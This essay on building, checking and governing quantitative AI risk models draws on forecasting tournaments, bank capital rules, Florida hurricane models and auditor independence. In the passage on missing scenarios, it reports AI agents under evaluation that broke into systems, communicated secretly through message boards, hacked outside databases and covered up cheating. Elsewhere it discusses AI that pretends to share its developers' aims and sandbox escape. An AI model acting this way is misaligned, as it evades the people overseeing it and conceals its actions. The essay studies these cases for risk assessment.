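The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing in the field to an IPCC assessment. It reviews published evidence and does not recommend policies. It mostly describes likelihood in words. The first edition, in January 2025, described expert opinion on loss of control within the next several years as ranging from those who found it implausible to those who found it likely. This describes the disagreement honestly, but "implausible" is as ambiguous as the verbal ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Using the IPCC's scale of words would remove that ambiguity but would not supply the missing probabilities.

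In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel could compare published risk models under this mandate, but the mandate gives it a weaker basis for building its own. On many risks, the panel would also find little quantitative work to synthesise.

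A network of national AI institutes, launched in November 2024 without China, has concentrated on measurement. Its members have jointly tested the same AI systems to learn how to make their results comparable. These tests could supply the risk indicators for a shared model. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is too new to have a track record.

None of these four is known to use a formal risk model. Governments have also made commitments on AI risk without one. Jackson and colleagues note that 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, where 16 developers made their own commitments. The bans on chemical and biological weapons didn't need a risk model because they treat certain risks as intolerable in any amount, so the parties had no acceptable level to calculate. Governments could prohibit a particular use of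 AI in the same way. They would be more likely to need a model to allow an activity within limits or to divide the cost of making it safer.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

The delegates used MIT's model to estimate how a given set of charges would affect a company's return from seabed mining, not to decide whether mining there was a good idea. A model of "the risk from AI" would lack this narrow focus, and the parties would first argue about its scope. Some narrower questions about AI risk do seem suitable for a shared model.

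Suppose American and Chinese officials worry that one government will mistake an accident involving a private company's AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other. They might assume, to use invented figures, ten serious cross-border incidents a year, a 10% chance that the victim's government misreads each one, and a 5% chance that it retaliates if it does. That gives 0.05 mistaken retaliations a year, or one every 20 years on average. If a quick exchange of technical evidence halved the chance of a misreading, the interval would double to 40 years. Both governments would gain from this, just as both sides could gain from changing the timing of the mining fee.

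Reliable data would be harder to get for AI than for sulphur emissions. IIASA could review a country's figures with its officials, and other countries could measure the sulphur that arrived downwind. With AI, the most important facts are what a system can do, how well its safeguards work and how its developer uses it internally. These are commercial secrets and may be military ones, and some governments may not know them about their own companies. Disclosure also carries risks, because a state that admits to a weak safeguard shows its rival where to attack, and revealing a new capability may speed up the race the state hoped to slow.

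Negotiators do not always need the secret number. In the example above, better communication halves the risk whether there are ten incidents a year or 30, so the two governments could agree on its relative benefit without disclosing how many incidents each has recorded. Klimont reports that in the air pollution talks, robust results often mattered more than the presentation of uncertainties. Here, a robust result would also protect confidential data. If the measure were expensive, however, the governments would need at least a rough count to know whether it was worth the cost.

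A neutral body could instead collect the figures in confidence and publish only a total, as the US Treasury's insurance exercise does. That exercise covers 700 insurers, so the total reveals little about any one of them. If only two countries took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The neutral body would have to publish something coarser, such as whether the combined risk was above or below a limit the two countries had already agreed. Data templates like the one for the Chinese seabed model would reveal even less, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a government had filled one in honestly.

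A trusted model builder is also harder to find for AI. IIASA had been bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for years before acid rain negotiators relied on its work. But much of the expertise in AI is in the companies whose products are under discussion, and most of those companies are in the two countries that distrust each other most. An institute with staff and money from both countries could begin with questions that involve no secrets. It would need to start well before a crisis, since RAINS took eleven years from first development to the Oslo protocol. Its researchers would also have to keep the model's structure stable while updating the numbers for each new generation of AI systems.

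With a good model, the parties would still have to decide who bears the burden. The cheapest way to reduce the total risk from AI might be to restrict a few leading developers, just as the cheapest way to protect the lakes was for country A to make all the cuts. The countries that host those developers would bear most of the cost, and might value their lead more than their share of the reduction in risk. A model could help the parties calculate what compensation would make the agreement acceptable to those countries. But if a government would not give up its lead for any compensation, a shared estimate of the danger would not change its position.

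## Whether the estimates are reliable enough for policy

Probabilities of AI catastrophe have entered politics, but nobody can check them the way governments negotiating over acid rain could measure how much sulphur landed downwind. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher published a resignation post, millions of people learned that AI specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), lawmakers and investors suddenly had to ask why companies are racing to build something their own staff fear.

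### The argument against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, start from the premise that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number alone isn't a reason. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. A forecaster can answer a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking for trust in their judgement.

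Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

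Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no tested theory covers either.

The estimates therefore have to rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among experienced forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

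According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster's record on other questions can't settle who is right, because ordinary scores hardly penalise exaggerating small risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If they answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, G's minimum affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it barely changes the score. Under a common rule that scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, F would need on the order of 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

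This result depends heavily on the set-up. If F and G answer the same questions, luck affects both scores almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. Forecasters could therefore demonstrate some skill at predicting rare events. But skill at predicting rare bank failures might not carry over to predicting human extinction, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of the argument.

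Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an uncertain forecaster should lean towards the top of their range. This second argument is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge in a note, the forecaster's best strategy is to report the mean of the range, which is also the figure that American nuclear regulators use.

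Exaggerated estimates matter because they could justify drastic policies. A 1% chance of killing four billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, enough to support stopping AI development altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to take such a step on so little evidence.

### Which uses the argument reaches

A government that leaves AI unrestricted also relies on a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if the probabilities are so unreliable.

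Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if that chance is 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. Officials who reject the rule as too expensive are acting as if the chance is lower, whether or not they state a figure. Writing down the break-even point can also narrow the dispute, since people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 10% can both support the rule. They still need an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk, which a headline probability of catastrophe doesn't provide. Another reader of the essay noted that developers make their systems controllable partly because customers want this, so it is hard even to define the risk "without safety measures" that a rule would reduce.

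Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they recommend investing in resilience, for example by paying people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic biology. They ask for a stronger justification before a government restricts companies because of harms that haven't happened. This approach works well for measures that are cheap and useful anyway, but a government with a fixed budget still has to decide whether hospitals, power grids or screening should come first. Poor estimates are often good enough for that decision, because if the figures for all the options are ten times too high, their order is still correct.

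Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to the demand for evidence itself. They warn that a good record can mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster. They also distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to document and disclose. They argue that missing evidence is a reason to pass the second kind of rule, because without such rules developers may never have to produce the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to this view than the dispute suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call on policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

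Their argument is strongest against a government that cites a total probability of extinction to justify a costly restriction. It is much weaker against estimates of cybercrime, where past attacks provide comparable cases. They accept forecasts of AI's progress on benchmarks and its economic effects, and they do not object to companies using forecasts of existential risk in their own decisions.

The replies support using a risk model to rank options or to decide what to investigate, but a regulator enforcing a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs the absolute figure. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound.

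### Scenarios nobody listed

Current models can't supply that upper bound. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed out that if the listed scenarios cover only part of the danger, their total is a lower bound on the risk. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1% a year. If the listed scenarios add up to 1.5%, the system exceeds the limit however many scenarios are missing, provided the estimates for the listed ones aren't too high. If they add up to 0.5%, the regulator can't conclude that the system complies. An incomplete model can therefore support a decision to block a release much better than a decision to allow one.

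The summer's break-ins by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic tested how complete the lists were, because no human attacker was directing the agents. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal describes what happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the evaluators then gave the agents impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment.

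None of the main published models had a scenario for this. SaferAI's calculation starts with the number of human attackers, so with no attackers its expected harm is zero. The biological forecasts and the bioterrorism model also start with people who cause an epidemic. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about AI systems already in use that seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, but these agents were still being tested and did nothing on that scale.

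A fault-tree model of loss of control, published as a preprint in June 2026, came closest. It includes the failure of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an AI system, but only on a path that starts with AI improving itself. It also counts adversarial testing as a barrier against power-seeking AI, whereas in these incidents the break-ins began during tests. Researchers had discussed for years how an AI system might escape from confinement, but these models had not included a scenario, with a frequency and a cost, in which a routine evaluation leads to a break-in.

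The Breakthrough Journal essay emphasises that every high-profile incident occurred in a setting designed to test the limits of AI systems, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled standard safeguards in the Hugging Face case. This limits what the incidents reveal about products on sale. However, developers have to test each new system, so an estimate of the industry's total risk should include the risk from testing.

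Two teams can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have missed by writing their lists separately and comparing them. If one team finds 20 scenarios and the other finds 15, with ten on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30, and both teams have missed about five. But teams that have read the same papers will have too many scenarios in common, so the estimate of what is missing will be too low. For example, two teams of cybersecurity specialists might both have assumed that every attack has a human attacker.

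### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Missing scenarios make a total too low, but a static model can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model is based on January, when criminals make 100 attacks a month and 10% succeed. That implies 120 successes over the year. If defenders respond after three months and cut the success rate to 4%, there will be 66. If the attackers find a way around the new defence three months later and restore the old rate, there will be 102. If the defenders do nothing and the attackers double their attempts from July because the attacks are profitable, there will be 180. We can't tell from the January figures which of these will happen.

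Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other within a single attack, which can last for weeks. Modelling this feedback takes many more parameters. The alternative is to keep the model simple and revise it often. The workshop participants generally preferred to revise a model when the evidence changes, and not only on fixed dates. For example, they would revise it when a much more capable AI system appears or investigators document a new kind of attack. They worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

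Modellers need to list the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that they know when to revise the model. If they had listed the assumption that every cyberattack has a human attacker, they would have known from the summer's incidents which parts of the model to rebuild.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The interval that a Monte Carlo simulation produces around its central estimate doesn't measure how wrong the estimate could be, though readers may take it that way. The June preprint, for example, puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

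The model covers six threats. It gives each a starting probability and multiplies that by the chances that two or three barriers fail. For AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, the starting probability is 20% and the three barriers have 60%, 50% and 45% chances of failing, which gives 2.7%. The six results add up to about 12%.

Every input also has a range. The total is about 4% if all the inputs take their lowest values and about 30% if they all take their highest. Like MTAIR's, the simulation draws the inputs independently, although they are probably related. High and low draws therefore mostly cancel out, and the simulated total almost never comes near either figure. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, moving only the six starting probabilities to the ends of their ranges changes the total to 8.2% or 17.9%, well outside the interval.

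The preprint's abstract correctly attributes the narrow interval to the model's consistency. The interval measures how much the answer varies while the model's structure and ranges stay fixed. It doesn't include the chance that either is wrong, and running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand wouldn't change that.

The preprint also reports that its result agrees with experts' estimates. But the inputs came from expert surveys and reports, including Carlsmith's, and for many barriers the modellers note that they inferred the figure because no source states it. The agreement would count as validation only if the experts' estimates were evidence the modellers had not already used.

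Different ways of handling uncertainty can produce totals far outside such an interval. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. That is an eighth of the preprint's figure, although the two define the event differently.

### Checking parts of a model

Modellers cannot check a model of AI catastrophe against records of past events, as an insurer can with a flood model, because no such records exist and the models are meant to prevent the events that would supply them. They can still test some parts of the model.

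An uplift trial can test one step of a risk model. Suppose the model predicts that AI will raise novices' success rate at breaking into a practice network from 20% to 40%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 20 succeed without AI and 38 succeed with it, a rise of 18 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 30. This result is consistent with the predicted rise of 20 points but would have contradicted a predicted rise of 50. The modellers have to record their prediction before they see the result, and add the new data to the model only afterwards.

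Backtesting, which compares a model's output with past incidents, is most useful for frequent attacks. If one model puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 2% and another puts it at 0.2%, five years without a disaster barely help to choose between them, because that outcome has a probability of 90% under the first and 99% under the second.

The incident records are poor too. Sources disagree widely about the damage, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. Some incidents also come to light late. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both emerged only after the Hugging Face case, and a backtest run at the end of June would have missed them.

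Sensitivity analysis requires no new data: modellers change an input and see how far the total moves. If a large change makes little difference, an error in that input matters less. In the loss-of-control preprint, making access controls as strong or as weak as their range allows changes the total by about 4% of its value, while changing the starting probabilities moves it by 36–40%. However, the modellers chose the ranges, and they varied all six starting probabilities at once, whereas access controls affect only one of the six paths. An official who concluded from these figures that access controls hardly matter would be relying on the modellers' choice of structure.

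Modellers can also check whether Shapley values, which divide the total risk among its causes, rank those causes in the same order when calculated from each expert's estimates in turn. If the number of attackers ranks first for eight of nine experts, the experts' disagreements don't much affect that finding. If the order changes with every expert, it is too unreliable to use for choosing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe a stable order as a sign that the model is internally coherent, but a coherent model can still be inaccurate.

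### Comparing several models

No single method of estimating existential risks is reliable enough to use alone. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) summarise a review by Beard, Rowe and Fox that recommends using several methods and being more open about the limits of each. Jackson and colleagues likewise support ensembles, which are sets of models with different structures or assumptions. Confidence in a result increases when the models agree, and comparing them when they disagree shows which assumptions matter most.

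In an invented example, two teams model ransomware attacks on a country's hospitals. Model A describes many amateur criminals, and model B describes a few skilled groups that choose large hospitals.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year | 200 | 50 |
| Success rate | 10% | 40% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $20 million |
| **Expected harm a year** | **$40 million** | **$400 million** |
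| Harm prevented by offline backups | $20 million | $160 million |
| Harm prevented by faster security updates | $12 million | $80 million |
| Harm prevented by staff training | $4 million | $20 million |

The totals differ tenfold, but backups rank first, updates second and training third in both models. A health ministry could start with backups without settling who the attackers are. But it couldn't use the models to decide whether the hospitals stay within a limit of $100 million a year, because they do in model A and exceed it in model B.

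Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. AI risk models have no such record, so any weights would be arbitrary. A plain average of $220 million would hide the models' disagreement, so the ministry would do better to find out which kind of criminal is more common.

Two models can also give the same answer about which measure prevents more harm but different answers about which is better value for money. If backups cost $30 million a year and training costs $4 million, each dollar spent on training prevents $1 of harm in model A, compared with $0.67 for backups. In model B, backups are slightly better value, preventing $5.33 of harm per dollar compared with $5 for training.

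Models can also agree because they share a source or an omission. MTAIR, AMTAIR and the June preprint all draw on Carlsmith's report, so similar results from all three would be weaker evidence than similar results from three independent teams. The two hospital models both leave out criminals who copy patients' records and threaten to publish them, a threat that backups don't prevent. If this threat causes 1.5 times as much harm as locked files in each model, and faster updates reduce both kinds of harm by the same proportion, then updates prevent more harm than backups in both models, and the ranking that the teams agreed on is wrong.

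## Who builds, checks and sees the models

The teams behind the two hospital models overlooked the same threat by accident. But a developer that estimates the risk from its own system has a motive to overlook threats, because a low estimate lets it release sooner and spend less on safeguards. It also holds most of the evidence, such as records of how people use the system and how often its safeguards fail. Suppose a regulator caps the added harm at $100 million a year and an honest estimate is $120 million. If the developer lowers each of the four factors in a model like SaferAI's by 5%, the estimate falls to $98 million. None of the four changes would look suspicious, and the people who made them might believe each one was right.

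### Banks that calculate their own requirements

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. The international Basel rules set the minimum. The first version sorted loans into broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each. From 2007, a second version let banks use their own models, so that a lower estimated probability of default meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the models, and many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

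Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates on German loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years one bank's estimate for a firm could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same firm did not. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not, enough to cut the requirement on a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the capital required for loans under the new system would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

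Bad luck is a poor explanation for this, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans in the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The underestimation was also worst at banks with the most to gain from it, such as those short of capital. Yet Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The gap was larger for loans made after the reform. A supervisor looking for doctored figures might have found none, because the models themselves had become less accurate once money depended on them.

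Researchers could detect the bias because many firms default every year and several banks lend to the same firm. AI catastrophes provide no such record, but a regulator could still compare estimates of the same risk by asking each developer to assess a rival's system as well as its own. Rivals would have less data and might exaggerate, so a gap between the two estimates would help the regulator decide what to investigate but wouldn't establish which estimate was right.

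The Basel Committee later limited how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model. Under revisions agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must base its capital requirement on a total that is at least 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the standard formula requires €100 million of capital, the bank can save at most €27.5 million. An AI regulator could likewise publish a simple formula for each risk scenario and set a floor at a fixed share of the result, below which it would not count a developer's estimate. Developers would still have a reason to understate risk until their estimates reached the floor, and a developer whose safeguards really did bring the risk below it would get no credit for the difference. The regulator would also need a standard formula that people accept, and AI doesn't have one.

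Economists have found problems with the remedies too. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) argues that raising a floor on capital can reduce the supply of credit and so encourage more banks to adopt optimistic models. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) finds that the penalties for inaccurate models give banks only weak incentives to improve them. The reform also favoured large banks, since only they could afford the modelling. These banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard approach. If AI developers could earn looser limits by building elaborate risk models, the largest companies would probably benefit most too.

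### Checking a private model without publishing it

Florida's insurers use computer models of hurricane damage to justify what they charge homeowners. The companies that build these models refuse to reveal their trade secrets in public meetings, because competitors could attend. The state still checks the models, through the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which it created in 1995. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes how the checks work.

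A company first submits a document explaining how its model meets each of the commission's standards, with results for a common set of tests. The commission publishes the final version. A team of outside experts then visits the company and examines the secret parts of the model. The commission's members see some of this material in a closed meeting, on numbered copies that the company collects before anyone leaves the room. They then vote in public, and a model must meet every standard to be accepted. Insurers may use an accepted model in their rate filings but may not adjust it. The commission judges only the models. Under the law as published by the Florida Senate, the state's insurance regulators make the final decision on rates.

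In 2007, one company withdrew its new model to adjust it after the team of experts said it would not meet the standards (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). The commission also faced a complaint that it was failing to adapt to newer methods. This is a fair worry about any body that checks models against written standards, and it would be more serious in AI, where there is no agreed best method.

Florida also has a public hurricane model, which goes through the same review as the private ones. Section 627.06281 of the Florida Statutes lets the insurance regulator use it to review insurers' filings. A public AI risk model could serve the same purpose even if it were cruder than the developers' own models, because a large difference between their results would require an explanation.

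Florida's review of hurricane models has two advantages that reviews of AI risk models lack. First, the state's commission can compare a hurricane model with the insurance claims from past storms. Second, the companies it reviews sell their models to insurers, so they have a reason to please insurers but don't set insurance rates. By contrast, an AI developer that models its own system is both the modeller and the regulated company.

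In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer system design. The state's chief financial officer appoints the members for all five. The visiting team still included meteorologists and statisticians, but they don't vote. A legislature can reserve seats for experts, but a body can still lose that expertise if an official leaves the seats empty.

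### An official number that changed with the president

The US government's social cost of carbon is an estimate of the economic damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies compared it with what a proposed rule would cost industry. According to Lisa Friedman's reporting, the figure was $42 under President Obama, less than $5 in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. On this test, a rule that cost $20 for each ton it prevented would have been worthwhile under Obama and Biden but not under Trump, and a rule that cost $100 a ton would have been worthwhile only under Biden.

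Part of the difference came from value judgements. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and gave less weight to the future. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. At 3% it counts as about $5, and at 7% as 12 cents. US agencies have used all three rates. Anyone who models a long-term AI risk in money will also have to choose a discount rate.

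In May 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless their governing statutes "plainly required" it (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). It expected such cases to be "few to none" (Argus Media 2025, *White House ends use of carbon cost*). The instruction left agencies without a common figure for climate damage. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emission standards based on it (Resources for the Future, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*). The government therefore had fewer climate rules in which to use such a figure.

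The same could happen to an official AI risk estimate. Voters are entitled to elect a government that gives less weight to foreigners or to future generations, so some changes in an official estimate are legitimate. But readers can't tell from a single number whether it changed because of new evidence or different values. A government office could publish its results under several discount rates and definitions of harm, so that readers could see how much of a change came from new evidence. The legislature could also protect the estimate by requiring it by law, as the exception in the 2025 instruction suggests. A president can drop an executive practice with a memo but needs Congress to repeal a statute. However, if the law also fixed the method, the method would be hard to update when the science improved.

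### Who should build and who should challenge

Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe argued that AI developers should produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would then test, challenge or extend with their own information. This would put most of the cost on the companies that create the risk and know their systems best.

The German banks illustrate the main objection, because supervisors approved those models and the bias persisted. An evaluator who starts from the developer's model may also dispute its numbers without questioning its list of scenarios. Evaluators could write their own scenarios before they read the developer's, but this would duplicate much of the work. SaferAI recruited only nine specialists for its single panel, so there would soon be too few specialists to staff a second panel for every scenario.

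The workshop participants also wanted to stop any organisation from providing services to a developer and later auditing it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random. Suppose five evaluators would estimate the yearly harm from a system at $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. A developer that knows their habits and can choose its evaluator will get an estimate of $10 million. With random assignment, the expected estimate is $30 million.

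Such rules have drawbacks in a small field. The people best able to audit a developer have often learned how by working with one, and a strict ban would exclude many of them. Random assignment requires developers to give secure access to evaluators they didn't choose, and somebody has to vet them all. People also change employers. According to notes in the report by Ziosi and colleagues on California's AI law, one of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, so the state gains expertise this way too. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report. But a rule that applies only to organisations wouldn't cover an auditor who hopes to work for the company under review, and a waiting period before such a move would make auditing a less attractive job.

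### Who sees what, and who is protected

A detailed model of an attack can help attackers. The workshop participants therefore favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. In the earlier hospital example, the public could learn that the attack has three steps and that better monitoring removes the most risk. The regulator could also see that an intruder has a 30% chance of going unnoticed. Only reviewers with security clearance would learn which monitoring tool fails and how to get past it. Participants thought the structure of a model was often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

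Readers who can't see a model's numbers can't recompute its result, which is one of the main benefits of a formal model. A developer could also withhold a figure as dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Florida requires companies to identify every secret component of a model, and its reviewers examine those components themselves. An AI regulator that did the same would need secure premises and staff with security clearances, and the public would have to trust those staff without seeing the evidence.

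A developer that discovers a danger before it has a remedy may have a financial reason to stay silent. Suppose that reporting the danger would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being found out, which would cost $200 million. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $20 million, which makes it cheaper than reporting. The workshop participants suggested a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith before a fix exists. If this cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence. Even without a safe harbour, reporting would be cheaper if the chance of detection exceeded 25%, which is one reason to fund audits as well.

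But a safe harbour could protect negligent companies. A company might report every danger it can think of to gain immunity and then fix none of them, and victims could lose the right to compensation. Lawmakers could limit the protection to the act of reporting, so that a company remained liable for how it built the system and for any delay in fixing it. That would preserve victims' claims but give companies less reason to report dangers.

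The participants wanted a trusted third party outside both government and industry to handle reports of incidents and near misses. They cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential, voluntary reports since 1976 and doesn't punish those who make them. NASA, which runs the system, is a government agency but doesn't regulate airlines, so independence from the regulator may matter more than independence from government.

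Voluntary reports help reveal new kinds of failure but are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen. If the number of reports doubles, there may have been more incidents, or people may have become more willing to report them. A regulator might also learn that a dangerous practice is common without learning which companies to stop. In the EU, companies must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, so a neutral body that collects voluntary reports there would mainly add reports of near misses. The body would need permanent funding, and developers could threaten to withdraw any funding they provided.

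### Who could do the checking now

Public institutes have more experience testing AI systems than auditing risk models. The UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and its hacking abilities in April 2026. It also uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks that the workshop participants considered closer to real conditions than ordinary benchmarks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the kind of body the participants suggested as a template for AI. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but faces criticism over its resources. All three can provide or require evidence of what a system can do. To check a whole risk model, they would also need people who understand attackers, defences and expert elicitation. The workshop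 participants said that experts who know both a field such as cybersecurity and enough about AI are especially rare.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Private evaluators already do some of the checking. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, and SaferAI published an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case in July 2026 and a risk evaluation of the AI system GLM-5.2 in August. Seven people wrote the review and six wrote the evaluation, with one person working on both. If SaferAI also advised DeepMind, the rule against combining advice and audits would prevent it from auditing the company later.

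Florida's reviews of hurricane models give a rough idea of how many people regular checking of AI risk models would take. Florida's visiting team has 11 experts, and its commission accepted six models under its 2023 standards, or about three a year over a two-year cycle. Suppose eight AI developers each released three major systems a year, with a separate risk model for each of the EU's four named risks. That would be 96 models a year, 32 times Florida's number, and checking them at Florida's ratio would take about 350 experts. Reviewers could reuse their earlier work on parts of a model that hadn't changed, which would reduce the number considerably. But they would lack the agreed standards and decades of data that hurricane modellers have, so they would spend much of their time arguing about method.

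### When to check again

Even an accurate review can be of little use if it is slow. Suppose a developer replaces its leading system every four months and a review takes three months. If the review starts on the day of release, its result will describe the leading system for only one month. If the next review starts a year after the first, the latest official estimate will be about an older system for most of the year.

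Florida's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The commission adopted new standards in October 2025 and will vote between May and July 2027 on whether models meet them. Its approval then lasts until November 2029. This pace is reasonable for hurricane models because storms and houses change slowly.

Between scheduled reviews, a company must tell the commission without delay if it discovers that the version its customers use differs from the accepted one. If the difference changes the estimated losses in any postcode by more than 1%, the commission suspends its approval at once, even if the company considers the change harmless, and the company has 60 days to correct the model.

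Jackson and colleagues warn that updating an AI risk model only on a fixed schedule can leave it out of date during rapid change and waste effort when little has happened. Updating it in response to new evidence avoids much of both problems and can also limit the work each update requires. For example, if a new system affects only one of the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware model, each expert needs to revise only five of their 50 estimates.

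But somebody has to notice the trigger and admit that it has occurred. A developer usually knows first, and can avoid a review by describing a much more capable system as a minor update. Regulators could instead choose events that outsiders can see, such as a release, a public incident or a large rise in an independent test score. A review on a fixed date would catch gradual changes that even these events would miss, for example if criminals slowly learned to get more out of a system that hasn't changed.

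The best arrangement is probably to combine triggers with an expiry date, perhaps six months after each review. The regulator would then need a rule for late reviews. If an old estimate stayed valid until the review was finished, developers would benefit from the regulator's backlog. If it lapsed, a company might have to withdraw a system because the regulator was short of staff, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve whatever they were given. As a compromise, the company could keep selling the system but not give it new abilities or offer it to new groups of users until the review was finished.

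## What happens to human judgement when officials are given a model

Officials can misuse a risk model even if it has passed every review. Some will accept the estimate without thinking, and others will cite it only when it supports what they already decided. People who disagree about whether models improve or replace human judgement often have different uses in mind, because a model can play at least four roles in a decision.

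### Four roles for a model

In the earlier water company example, the AI Office estimated that a new AI system would add €34 million of harm a year. If a model only supplies that number, officials still have to judge whether to believe it and how much harm is too much.

A model can also expose assumptions. Officials might see that the €34 million depends on an 8% success rate for attackers, and that this rate came from a single evaluation. They can then ask for a better test, or point out a kind of attack the model leaves out.

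A model that recommends an action must rank the options by some goal, such as preventing the most harm per euro. In choosing that goal, the people who built the model have already made some of the value judgements, and officials need to notice where their own goals differ.

Finally, the law can make a model's estimate decisive, for example by automatically blocking every release with an estimate above €30 million. Nobody judges the individual case, so people use judgement only beforehand, when they choose the limit, the method and the exceptions. American nuclear regulators avoid this arrangement by weighing risk estimates with other evidence.

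### Formulas and experts

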